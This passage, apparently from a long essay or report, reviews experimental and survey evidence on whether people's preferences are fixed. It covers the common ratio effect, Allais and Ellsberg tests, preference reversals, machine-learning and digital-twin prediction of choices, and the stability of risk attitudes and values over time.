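Multiplying the second line by four gives 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first line. This is true however cautious the person is and however much they care about money. Their choices break the independence axiom, because C is a 25% chance of getting A, and D is a 25% chance of getting B.

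The French economist Maurice Allais published this test, now called the common ratio test, in 1953, along with the more famous Allais paradox. In the paradox, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. The first choice implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second implies that it is smaller. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) took this to show that the step from a 99% chance to certainty matters more to people than the step from 10% to 11%. Their model, prospect theory, multiplies the value of each outcome by a weight that can differ from its probability.

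A person who always chooses A and D may still know exactly what they want. They could rank every gamble and keep the same ranking for life, and a modeller could describe their choices with the right weights. So the common ratio test is evidence against the formula used in the nurse's table, and only indirectly against the idea that people's wants are fixed.

### When noise looks like a violation

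*How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) covers 143 versions of the test from 39 articles, with different prizes and odds and 14,909 pairs of answers. The usual effect appeared in 59% of the versions, there was no clear effect in 30%, and the effect was reversed in 10%, with more people choosing B and C than A and D. The Allais paradox was less reliable, appearing in 47% of 81 versions and reversing in 20%. The common ratio effect was more likely when the experimenter divided the chances by a larger number, when the two prizes were close in size, and when the sums were large and imaginary. When the sums were large and real, people most often took the safer option both times, which is consistent with expected utility.

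Some of the people who chose A and D may have had ordinary utility functions and chosen unreliably. Suppose a woman's utilities are 0 for nothing, 0.9 for 3,000 and 1 for 4,000. Then A scores 0.9 against 0.8 for B, and C scores 0.225 against 0.2 for D, so she would always choose A and C if she never slipped. But C and D are closer together than A and B, so she is more likely to slip when choosing between them. With the formula for unreliable choice from Section 1 and a β of 20, she chooses A 88% of the time but C only 62% of the time. Her pairs of answers would come out like this:

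| Answers | How often |
|---|---|
| A and C | 55% |
| A and D (the usual violation) | 33% |
| B and C (the reverse violation) | 7% |
| B and D | 5% |

An experimenter who tested a thousand people exactly like her would report a strong common ratio effect, even though they all had the same fixed utility function.

In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem by asking for valuations instead of choices. With Kahneman and Tversky's numbers, a participant would first state the certain sum they value exactly as much as an 80% chance of 4,000. They would then state the sum for which a 25% chance is exactly as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. An expected utility maximiser gives the same sum both times, while someone with a real common ratio preference gives a larger sum the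 second time. Among 900 people tested online, the researchers found no systematic difference between the two sums. They then gave the same people ordinary choices and showed that noise could produce the common ratio effect even in those whose valuations showed no such preference.

### The replies

In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues in Zurich replied by testing people one at a time. They asked 115 students to choose between lotteries in 18 pairs, showing each pair 11 times with other choices in between. One pair offered 16 Swiss francs for certain or an 80% chance of 21 francs, and its partner offered a 25% chance of 16 francs or a 20% chance of 21. On the pairs used for the main tests, students gave the same answer all 11 times in only 42% of cases, and every student changed their answer at least once.

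To separate preferences from noise, the researchers also timed the answers, because people decide faster when they have a strong preference. They measured the time from the start of each of the 11 repetitions. They infer a true preference for the safe option if, at every moment, the student has already chosen it in at least as many repetitions as the risky option, and in more of them at some moment. They prove that any model from a very broad family that fits such data must give the safe option the higher utility, whatever shape the noise has. When the condition fails, they draw no conclusion. For instance, one student chose the risky lottery in 6 of 11 repetitions, but the timing did not establish a preference, so the researchers did not count this as a violation.

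The condition held about 89% of the time. In one set of common ratio questions, 61% of the students with clear preferences in both pairs truly preferred the risky lottery when the chances were scaled down, but only 9% preferred it when the alternative was certain. In the other two common ratio sets, the figures were 65% compared with 12%, and 52% compared with 14%. The Allais paradox was weaker and appeared in two sets out of three.

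Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, defend choices as evidence but propose a stricter test. They count a violation only if the majority switches from A over B to D over C, or from B over A to C over D, though one of the two majorities can be an exact tie. The unreliable woman would pass this test, since she chooses C more often than D. They found the common ratio effect in 41% of the 143 versions and its reverse in 7%. In the 2024 data, they found each in 10% of cases.

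They also criticise the valuations, because average valuations in two questions can differ just because one question is noisier. Suppose a man's utility for money is its square root, and a gamble has a utility of 4 for him, so he should value it at 16. If noise pushes the utility up or down by 1, he says either 25 or 9, which averages 17. If noise pushes it up or down by 3, he says either 49 or 1, which averages 25. The 2024 team knew about this problem and also counted how often one valuation exceeded the other, but that method needs assumptions about the noise too. If the scaled-down question is the noisier one, as seems likely, the error in the averages would create a common ratio effect rather than hide one, so it doesn't obviously explain why the 2024 experiment found none.

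Echenique and Tserenjigmid's other explanation is more convincing. The 2024 experiment covered a wider range of prizes and odds, and in many combinations one option is so much better that nobody would switch. They simulated a person who follows prospect theory and therefore violates expected utility. This person made the pair of choices that reveals the violation in only 383 of 3,645 combinations.

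The majority test can give the wrong answer when the data come from a crowd. Suppose 60% of a group prefer A and C, and 40% prefer B and D. Everyone chooses their preferred option on the first question, so 60% choose A. On the second, those who prefer C choose it only 55% of the time because the two options seem close, while the others have a stronger preference and choose C only 20% of the time. Overall, 41% choose C, so the majority has switched even though everyone has a fixed utility function. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a test that allowed every pattern of this kind would allow almost anything. The looser test detected their simulated violator in 3 of 10,000 trials, whereas the majority test detected it in 9,727. That is a good reason not to use the looser test, but the majority test is still unreliable for crowds. The Zurich experiment is better evidence because it compares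 each student's choices only with that student's other choices.

The 2024 team has since found an effect in valuations as well. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested 2,102 people on 20 combinations of odds. On average, people showed a modest common ratio preference, which grew as the chances were scaled down further and disappeared when they were scaled down only a little. The Allais paradox appeared close to Allais's original numbers but reversed over much of the range. None of the leading alternatives to expected utility, including prospect theory in its usual forms, predicts this combination of results. People also differed widely, and the most common pattern of attitudes accounted for only 15% of observations. The researchers estimate that about half the variation in valuations came from real differences in preference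 and the rest from noise.

It now seems fairly clear that many people violate expected utility on questions like Kahneman and Tversky's, but that noise made the violation look bigger and more general than it is. A modeller could not fix the nurse's table by adding the same standard correction to everyone's.

### Ellsberg's urn and the missing probability

Allais's questions give people the odds. In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg devised a test for cases where they have to judge the odds themselves, as Savage's cook did with the egg. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and you can choose between these bets:

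| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $100 if red | $100 if black |
| Second choice | $100 if red or yellow | $100 if black or yellow |

People commonly bet on red in the first choice and on black or yellow in the second. If they have probabilities for the three colours, the first choice means that red is more likely than black. The second means that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

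and therefore that black is more likely than red. Adjusting the utilities doesn't help, because every bet has the same two results, $100 or nothing. Suppose that money were worth more to the person when a certain colour came up, as it was to Mr Smith when his wife lived. Yellow would still add the same amount to both sides of the second choice, and the contradiction would remain.

The chances of winning the two popular bets are known exactly, one third and two thirds, while the chances of winning the others are not. Many people dislike not knowing the odds, and they can still dislike it after reflection. Ellsberg reported that when he tested Savage, whose own axioms rule out this pair of choices, Savage made it and wanted to stick to it.

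The 40% in the nurse's table now looks less reliable. If her father's doctors can't tell her how likely he is to get worse, she may avoid the new post partly because the odds are unknown. She may never have had a precise probability in mind, so a modeller who insists on inferring one might get 40% from one choice and 25% from another, even though her view of her father's health hadn't changed.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

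A person with a fixed utility function should reveal the same ranking however someone asks for it. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often do not. Suppose one bet gives a 90% chance of $10 and another gives a 10% chance of $90. Both pay $9 on average. People tend to choose the safer bet, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they tend to ask more for the one with the big prize.

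Suppose a man chooses the safer of two bets, but would sell it for $8 and the other for $12. If these prices are what the bets are worth to him, he values the riskier bet more, which contradicts his choice. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit evidence of such reversals. They tried to rule out explanations such as weak incentives, but the reversals persisted. A common explanation is that naming a price in dollars makes people focus on the dollar prize, while choosing makes them think more about whether they will win.

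Schneider and Shor (2016), in *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, asked people to choose between lotteries from the common ratio test, price them and rate how happy they would be with them. The answers differed systematically between the three tasks. This suggests that the 2024 and Zurich experiments may disagree without either team being wrong, because people may show a common ratio preference when they choose and a much weaker one when they name a price. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues make a related point, that valuations are typically biased compared with choices.

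If so, this is worse for fixed objectives than a simple violation of independence. Somebody who always chooses A and D at least has a ranking. If the ranking depends on the method used to measure it, the person has two, and there may be no fact about which is the real one. The health service could ask its nurses what pay rise they would need to accept each post, or it could offer them pairs of posts and record their choices. If the two methods gave opposite rankings, the data alone would not show which one its program should use.

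### Giving different answers on purpose

So far, this section has treated noise in people's choices as slips. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva tested that assumption in an experiment published in 2017. They asked people some questions several times in a row and told them in advance that the questions would be repeated. A large majority still gave different answers to the same question, though it had not changed and they can hardly have forgotten the answer they had just given.

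Suppose an experimenter asks for the same choice three times and pays out one of the three answers at random. Someone who answers "A, A, B" has created a lottery with a two in three chance of A and a one in three chance of B. Under expected utility, this mixture is worse than the better of the two options unless the person is exactly indifferent, so only indifferent people should give mixed answers. McGranaghan and colleagues conclude from several studies of this kind that people often prefer to mix, though the design cannot identify people who dislike mixing. In their own experiment, people tended to like a mixture of a certain sum and a gamble more than expected utility allows. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney let people choose how much weight to give each of two lotteries. About half of those who answered gave some weight to both. Adeney found that random choice explained these mixtures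 best, and 75% to 80% of them were consistent with it.

People can have sensible reasons for varying their answers. The young man in Section 2, who could not rank the army against the church, might say "army" today and "church" tomorrow without making a mistake on either day. Others may want to spread their risk, or to avoid blaming themselves for a single bad choice. A program that treats all variation as error will average the young man's answers and give him the career that comes out slightly ahead. This method is right only for people whose answers vary by mistake.

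### Mistakes or real wants

If people violate the axioms by mistake, a program that corrects for these mistakes may serve them better than their own choices do, but if they mean what they choose, the program overrules them.

When Savage first saw Allais's questions, he gave the usual pair of answers. He then rewrote the gambles as tickets in a numbered draw and saw that the two questions differed only in tickets that paid the same whichever gamble he chose, so he changed one of his answers. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that many people kept their answers even after reading an argument for the axiom that such tickets should not affect the choice.

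Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested the question more directly. People in their laboratory first said, with money at stake, which of several rules they wanted their decisions to follow. 60% endorsed all six standard axioms on offer, and 64.5% endorsed none of the control rules included for comparison, so most were not simply agreeing to everything. They then chose between lotteries. If someone's choices broke a rule they had endorsed, the experimenters pointed out the conflict and let them reconsider. Many people then revised their lottery choices to fit the axioms.

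This is good evidence that some violations are mistakes by people's own standards. People also made the decision themselves by examining a rule, accepting it and changing their minds, which is what agency means here. But an axiom can sound better in the abstract than in a particular case, and people may guess what an experimenter hopes to see. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that the experiments on this question all involve some "education" or "preaching". The people who kept their original choices, even if they were fewer, are a problem for anyone who wants to apply the axioms to everybody.

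The economist Ryan Oprea tried to test whether choices follow fixed preferences by comparing lotteries with riskless "mirrors". A lottery might offer a 10% chance of $25. Its mirror, in an example from the research blog Data Colada, pays 10% of $25 for certain, which is $2.50, but the payment is described in a similarly complicated way. Because a mirror involves no risk, attitudes to risk cannot affect its value, and people who misjudge that value have made a mistake.

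With real lotteries, people tend to overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones, and to do the opposite with losses. In *Simplicity Equivalents* (Oprea, 2022), an early version of the study, this pattern was 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and people who showed it strongly in one tended to show it strongly in the other. The published version, *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024), concludes that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of working out what a lottery is worth. *Simplicity Equivalents* suggests that training or nudging could correct such choices and leave people better off.

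The participants may have misunderstood the mirrors. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, found that 75% of them had made errors on the comprehension questions, and that the close match between lotteries and mirrors came from this group. Oprea objects in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025) that among the other 25% the pattern disappears in the median but remains in the average. Both could be right if most people who understood the mirrors valued them correctly and a minority made large errors. In that case, complexity would explain only some people's choices.

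### Three ways of finding mistakes, and three answers

The economist Douglas Bernheim and colleagues have compared this method with two others. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, who knew the person's objectives and could optimise perfectly, would choose differently. They ran experiments with over 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions, and got three answers about the common ratio effect:

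| Method | Verdict on the common ratio effect |
|---|---|
| Test whether people understood the question | No sign that the effect is a mistake |
| Ask how confident they are in their choice | People who do *not* show the effect may be making a mistake |
| See whether they make the same choices when there is no risk | The effect is a mistake |

The understanding test is the most reliable of these, but it misses many choices that are clearly wrong in the risk-free tasks. People had low confidence for various reasons. Some were unsure whether their gamble would win, which is no reason to think they chose badly, and others were nearly indifferent. The risk-free comparison was affected by the confusion that Banki and colleagues had described. When Bernheim and colleagues made it more obvious that the risk-free tasks had no risk, or looked only at people who understood this, the common ratio effect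 became much weaker in those tasks but remained strong in the risky ones.

This seriously weakens the claim that the common ratio effect is mostly a mistake, but it does not prove that the effect is what people really want, since a person can understand a question perfectly and still compare the options badly. The disagreement between methods is a practical problem for a program that corrects people's choices. Depending on which method its designers picked, it could "correct" people who choose A and D, people who don't, or nobody.

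### The rational agent inside

In a 2016 article on "preference purification", Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to any attempt by economists to remove mistakes from people's choices and find what they would have chosen without them. They argue that this assumes each person contains a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell that distorts those preferences before the person chooses. Nobody has found such an agent, and psychologists have no theory of how it would work.

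Suppose someone in a cafeteria takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even with full information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control, they might still want whatever they see first, because none of these makes a desire independent of where the food is. Neither choice would then be a mistake, and there would be no hidden ranking of cake and fruit for an economist to recover. Anyone who arranged the counter "in line with the customer's true preferences" would be using their own preferences instead of the customer's.

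The objection fits the evidence on choosing and pricing. If someone chooses one bet but puts a higher price on another, removing their errors will reveal a single ranking only if they already had one. The objection fits Nielsen and Rehbeck's results less well. People who endorse a rule and then revise a choice to follow it want their choices to be consistent, so an economist is not reading that preference into them. However, they may have created the consistency during the experiment rather than found it in preferences they already had.

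The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden that economists can correct mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. If a woman chooses a dish because she wrongly thinks it has no nuts, we can say what she would have chosen had she known. The framework used by Bernheim and colleagues makes this reply more precise by separating three problems, which are misunderstanding a choice, having the wrong objective, and failing to pick the best option for one's objective. They doubt that any evidence could prove that someone who understood a choice and picked the best option for their objective should have had a different objective. They also don't require that objective to take the form of expected utility. A person who understands all four of Kahneman and Tversky's options and wants A and D may therefore be making no mistake.

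The reply works for the dish with nuts, but less well for the cafeteria. Bernheim and colleagues drop the axioms about risk, but they still define an improvable choice by comparing it with what would best serve the person's objectives, which requires objectives definite enough to make that comparison. In their experiments, low confidence could mean, among other things, that people were unsure what they ought to want. The person at the cafeteria counter may be equally unsure without having misunderstood anything.

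Correcting a false belief also doesn't require choosing for the person. If a nurse turns down a post because she has misread the salary, the health service can tell her the right figure and ask again. If she knows the salary, the odds and everything else, and still gives different answers when the wording of the offer changes, the health service has no fact left to tell her. Nobody could then justify a program that steered her towards one answer as correcting a mistake, unless they had other evidence that she had made one.

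## Evidence from large datasets and long-term surveys

In Dostoyevsky's 1864 novella *Notes from the Underground*, the narrator, a bitter former civil servant, argues with imaginary reformers who think that people do wrong only because they don't know their own interests. The reformers expect science to list those interests and calculate every human action in advance, as in a table of logarithms. The narrator answers that their lists always leave out people's desire to choose for themselves, even stupidly and against their own advantage. He says that if anyone did find a formula for all our desires, we would stop desiring anything and become something like organ stops, because nobody wants to choose by rule.

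He claims both that no complete formula can exist and that one would abolish choice. Either claim could be true without the other. A formula might predict everything the nurse does and still leave her free to choose, or the search for one might fail for mundane reasons, such as careless answers. Researchers can use data to test how close anyone has come to a formula, but not to settle whether it would abolish choice.

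The narrator knows the objection that a wish for independence is just one more interest to add to the list. A modeller could give the nurse 10 extra points for surprising everybody. But whether she surprises them depends on what they expect, so the value of each option would change whenever someone published a forecast of her choice.

### Predicting choices between gambles

In *Cognitive model priors for predicting human decisions* (2019), Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues released over 240,000 judgements on more than 13,000 choices between gambles. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues used 9,831 of these choices to compare theories. They used a neural network to search for the best-fitting shape for the utility function, which earlier researchers had usually guessed, and then relaxed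 the theory's assumptions one at a time.

| What the model allows | Problems where it picked the more popular gamble |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with any utility function for money | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, which also reweights the probabilities | 82.3% |
| Any rule, including one where a gamble's value depends on the alternative | 84.8% |
| A mixture of two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities | 84.2% |

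A single utility function therefore predicts what most people choose about four times in five, and dropping every assumption adds less than four percentage points. This is a better result for expected utility than the laboratory anomalies might suggest. But the measure is lenient, because it counts a prediction as correct if the model names the more popular gamble, whether 55% or 95% of people chose it. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) quote the average squared error in the predicted share in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*. It is 0.0204 for prospect theory and 0.0113 for the mixture. Taking square roots, the typical error is about 14 percentage points for prospect theory and 11 for the mixture.

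The biggest improvement came from letting a gamble's value depend on the one offered beside it. This counts against a fixed objective, under which £50 has the same utility whatever else is on offer. The mixture model shows one way this could work. It blends a utility function that treats gains and losses alike with one that gives losses extra weight, and the blend depends on the best and worst prizes on offer and how much the prizes vary.

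Some of the improvement may come from participants' carelessness. Peterson and colleagues found that prospect theory did especially badly, compared with the unrestricted model, when one gamble was better than the other in every respect, and they gave the mixture model a special rule for these cases. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* reports that choices in such cases were oddly close to fifty-fifty in this dataset, and suggests that participants were choosing more noisily than usual. Learning when people stop paying attention will improve a model's predictions without showing that their wants depend on context.

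Machine learning has had similar success in predicting choices that depend on guessing what someone else will do. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games. Its neural network predicted these decisions better than the leading theories of strategic choice.

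### Predicting one person

Dostoyevsky's narrator could accept all this, because it is harder to forecast what a particular person will do than what a group will do. An insurer, for example, can predict how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained on written records of 160 psychological experiments, in which over 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from a description of the task and the choices so far. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), Centaur matched human behaviour better than existing psychological models, including on tasks outside its training data.

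Centaur's data did not follow the same people from one experiment to another. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected data that followed 591 people across 12 tasks, and trained a model to predict someone's choices in one task from their behaviour in another. When predicting choices involving risk or delay from a different kind of task, the model gave the choices people actually made a typical probability of roughly 49%, compared with 45% for Centaur and 48% for an ordinary language model with no training on such data. The improvement depended on showing the model the right person's behaviour, so some personal tendencies do carry over between tasks, but the improvement was small.

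A "digital twin" is a language model given detailed information about one person so that it can answer as that person would. Many studies use *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), by Peng, Gui and colleagues, compared some of these people with their twins in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. Random answers scored 0.629, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and a model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746. Almost all of the twins' accuracy therefore came from general patterns in how people answer. The twins were slightly better than the models with less information at telling people apart, but the average correlation between twin and human was only 0.20.

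More recent simulations are much better. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. In the current version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answers on each person's behalf 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

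| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude with the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude with the person's interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model with the same information, trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People contradict themselves on about a fifth of the questions within two weeks. Claude's accuracy in predicting their answers is two thirds of the way from that of the crudest guess to people's own consistency, and the trained model's is nearly four fifths of the way.

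*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) is right that noise in people's answers limits how well any twin can match them, but that limit can be higher than the 79.5% retest figure, because a good enough model could predict a person's answer better than their own previous answer does. Suppose a woman says "yes" to a question 70% of the time, at random. Her answers on two occasions will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 70% of the time.

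*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents Chiron, the most recent of these models, which was trained on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments. Its average accuracy in predicting individuals across 29 kinds of behaviour is 0.504, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models on the same tests.

The simulations do worst where people choose with money at stake. In Park and colleagues' five economic games, which tested traits such as generosity and trust, Claude's average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when it was given the interview and surveys. Guessing the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and using people's own retest choices gave 0.21. One reason is that the simulated people were more like the maximisers of economic theory than real people are, staying closer to the choice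 that earns the most. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same tendency in a task that involves guessing which of two unequally likely events will come next. The best strategy is to guess the likelier event every time, which every model they tested did but only 30% of people did.

The narrator's claim that no formula can exist is hard to refute, since he can always point to a model's remaining errors. But those errors keep getting smaller, and they are weak evidence for his claim because they also arise when people misread a question or when the model's data leave out something important in their lives.

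### A formula with no objective in it

Suppose the person in the cafeteria from Section 3 always takes whatever is at the front of the counter. An observer can use this fixed rule to predict every lunch, even though the rule doesn't include an objective. The observer doesn't need to know whether the person likes cake more than fruit, and the person may not have a preference.

Centaur is a much larger formula of this kind. It gives a probability for the next choice in a transcript without anyone having to specify what the participant wants. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describes it as a step towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise questions whether matching people's behaviour shows that a model shares the mechanisms behind it.

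Zhu, Xie and colleagues trained a language model to explain its reasoning before predicting how many people would choose each gamble. It predicted about as well as models that gave only the numbers. When the researchers replaced the human data with simulated choices that maximised average winnings, the model's explanations changed to match. The explanations therefore depend on patterns in the data, but this does not show that any participant reasoned as they describe.

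Even if a hospital can predict that a nurse will accept whichever of two posts it mentions first, it doesn't know which one to give her.

### Whether attitudes to risk last

A fixed objective also has to stay the same from year to year. The largest body of evidence on this concerns people's willingness to take risks. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 358 measures from surveys that had questioned 579,114 people, most of them using one of three methods:

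| Method | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Ask people how willing they are to take risks | 0.61 |
| Ask how often they do risky things, such as drinking or gambling | 0.60 |
| Have them choose between gambles or play a similar game | 0.25 |

Reliability here is the share of the measured differences between people that is not random error. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites a correlation of 0.8 between two tests a week or two apart as the usual standard for a reliable measure. Choices between gambles, which von Neumann and Morgenstern used to construct utility, are by far the least reliable of the three.

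Random error lowers the correlation between two tests as much after a week as after ten years, so unreliable answers alone don't show that people's attitudes have changed. But for self-ratings and reported behaviour, the correlation fell substantially as the gap between tests grew, so something about the people or their lives must have changed. These correlations only compare people with one another, however. If everybody became equally more cautious with age, the correlation would stay high even though everyone's attitude had changed.

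The measures also correlate weakly with one another. The average correlation between two of them was 0.17, and between measures of different kinds it was around 0.1 or less. Differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in these correlations, so noise does not seem to be the main reason they are weak. People may not have one general attitude to risk. A man who drives too fast can also fully insure his house, and one utility function might cover both if it included the pleasure of driving. But the health service could not use a nurse's choices between lotteries to judge how much she minds the risk of moving to another city.

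### Values over decades

The General Social Survey has asked Americans about their values since 1972, and the World Values Survey has done so in many countries since 1981. In the General Social Survey, support for same-sex marriage rose from about 11% in 1988 to 68% in 2018. The sociologist Dawn Baunach analysed the figures up to 2010 and found that most of the shift came from people changing their minds rather than from younger people replacing older ones.

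This may be an unusual case. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) analysed the answers of people who took the survey three times over four years. On most topics, each person's answers varied around a settled position, and lasting changes were concentrated in a few areas, including gay rights. Most adults' values therefore seem fairly stable over a few years, though they can change a great deal over a few decades.

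People may also be poor judges of how much they will change. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published studies of over 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change in the next ten. At every age, people reported more change than people ten years younger predicted. The researchers called this the "end of history illusion". In one study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier perform now.

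Critics objected that this pattern can appear without any illusion. If everyone's score for some trait is equally likely to rise or fall by one point over ten years, the best prediction for each person is no change, yet everyone will later truthfully report a change of one point. People may also exaggerate how different they used to be. The researchers checked their personality results against a survey that had tested the same people about ten years apart, and the actual changes were closer to what people remembered than to what they predicted. They had no such check for values. The objection about direction does not apply to the bands, because a favourite can hardly become more of a favourite, but the prices in that comparison were hypothetical.

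If the illusion is real, asking the nurse to approve a fixed objective would be a weak safeguard. At thirty she might sincerely agree to a table of utilities for the rest of her career because she underestimates how much she will change.

### Changed tastes or changed circumstances

Stigler and Becker would say that none of this shows a change in tastes. Their 1977 article discusses someone who comes to love classical music after years of listening. On their account, the person always wanted musical enjoyment, and practice has made an hour of listening produce more of it. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?* summarises their thesis as the claim that differences in what people consume, over time or between households, come entirely from changes in things like prices and incomes. It also cites research by Dasgupta and colleagues, who tested this for attitudes to risk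 and found that they were stable over time but differed significantly between people, which supports only half of the thesis.

Addiction looks like the hardest case for a fixed utility function, and in 1988 Becker and Kevin Murphy set out to explain it with one. In their model, what someone gets from smoking depends on how much they smoke now, *c*, and on a stock of past smoking, *S*. In a simple yearly version:

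utility this year = *u*(*c*, *S*)

next year's *S* = (1 − δ) × *S* + *c*

δ is the fraction of the stock that wears off each year. The function *u* never changes, but *S* does. A larger stock makes the person worse off, because of damage and tolerance, and also makes smoking more attractive compared with not smoking.

Here is a made-up example in which the stock lasts only one year:

| | Smokes this year | Does not smoke this year |
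|---|---|---|
| Did not smoke last year | 12 | 10 |
| Smoked last year | 6 | 1 |

Suppose a woman gives each year half the weight of the year before. If she has never smoked, staying a non-smoker is worth 20 (10 + 5 + 2.5 + …), while starting and continuing is worth 18 (12 + 3 + 1.5 + …), so she doesn't start. If she smoked last year, continuing is worth 12 (6 + 3 + 1.5 + …), while quitting is worth 11 (1 + 5 + 2.5 + …), so she continues.

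Two women could therefore have identical tastes and perfect foresight, yet one could smoke for life and the other never start, because only the first smoked during a bad year. If a new tax then took one point off every year of smoking, carrying on would be worth only 10 and the smoker would quit. Her utility function would be the same as before, although her friends would say she had gone off cigarettes.

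The model is ingenious, and unlike a theory of simple habit, it predicts that news of a future price rise should affect smoking today. Suppose a non-smoker gives each year only 0.3 times the weight she gives the year before. Starting is now worth 14.6 to her and staying a non-smoker 14.3, so she starts. If the government announces that the same tax will begin next year, starting is worth 14.1, so she stays a non-smoker.

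Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman reported in 1994 that cigarette sales in American states responded to future prices. But in 2004 Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst showed that the usual statistical method, applied to national sales figures, also makes milk, eggs and oranges look addictive. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi found better evidence in 2001 that smokers react to taxes before the taxes take effect. They also showed that people who look ahead but keep putting off quitting would react too, so the reaction is evidence of foresight, not of a fixed objective. The smoker in the table has no reason to want anyone to stop her, unlike the many smokers who pay for help with quitting, or an unwilling addict who wishes the craving would go away.

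### Telling the two apart

One test is to look for choices that no unchanging utility function could explain. Suppose a household buys basket A when basket B is cheaper, and a few years later buys B when A is cheaper. If its wants depend only on what is in the baskets, they must have changed. But Stigler and Becker could reply that the household learned to cook in between, and that cooking skill belongs in the function.

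Studying people who move helps separate the effect of their circumstances from the effect of what they bring with them. Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow (2012) studied Americans who had moved between states where different brands were popular. About 60% of the difference between the movers' purchases and their new neighbours' disappeared as soon as they moved, presumably because prices, shops and advertising were different. The other 40% faded very slowly, and decades later the movers still bought more of the brands popular in their old state. Prices in the new state can't explain that, so the movers must have brought something with them, which most people would call a taste and Stigler and Becker would call a stock of past consumption.

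To tell which it is, a researcher would have to specify in advance what the stock consists of, how to measure it apart from the choices it is meant to explain, and how fast it wears off. The theory then makes the risky prediction that the person will go back to the old choices once the stock has worn off and the old prices and income have returned. If they don't, their tastes have changed. A better test would assign the experience at random, for example by giving some people a year of free concerts and comparing them with others much later. If a modeller can invent a new stock after every surprise, the thesis that tastes never change fits any result, which is also the weakness of unlimited redescription of outcomes.

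The dispute matters less than it seems to for the program that assigns nurses to posts. Even if a nurse has one utility function for life, her whole history is an input to it. A table that the health service filled in when she was thirty will be out of date when she is fifty, whether her tastes have changed or only the stocks she has built up.

### Predictable people and organ stops

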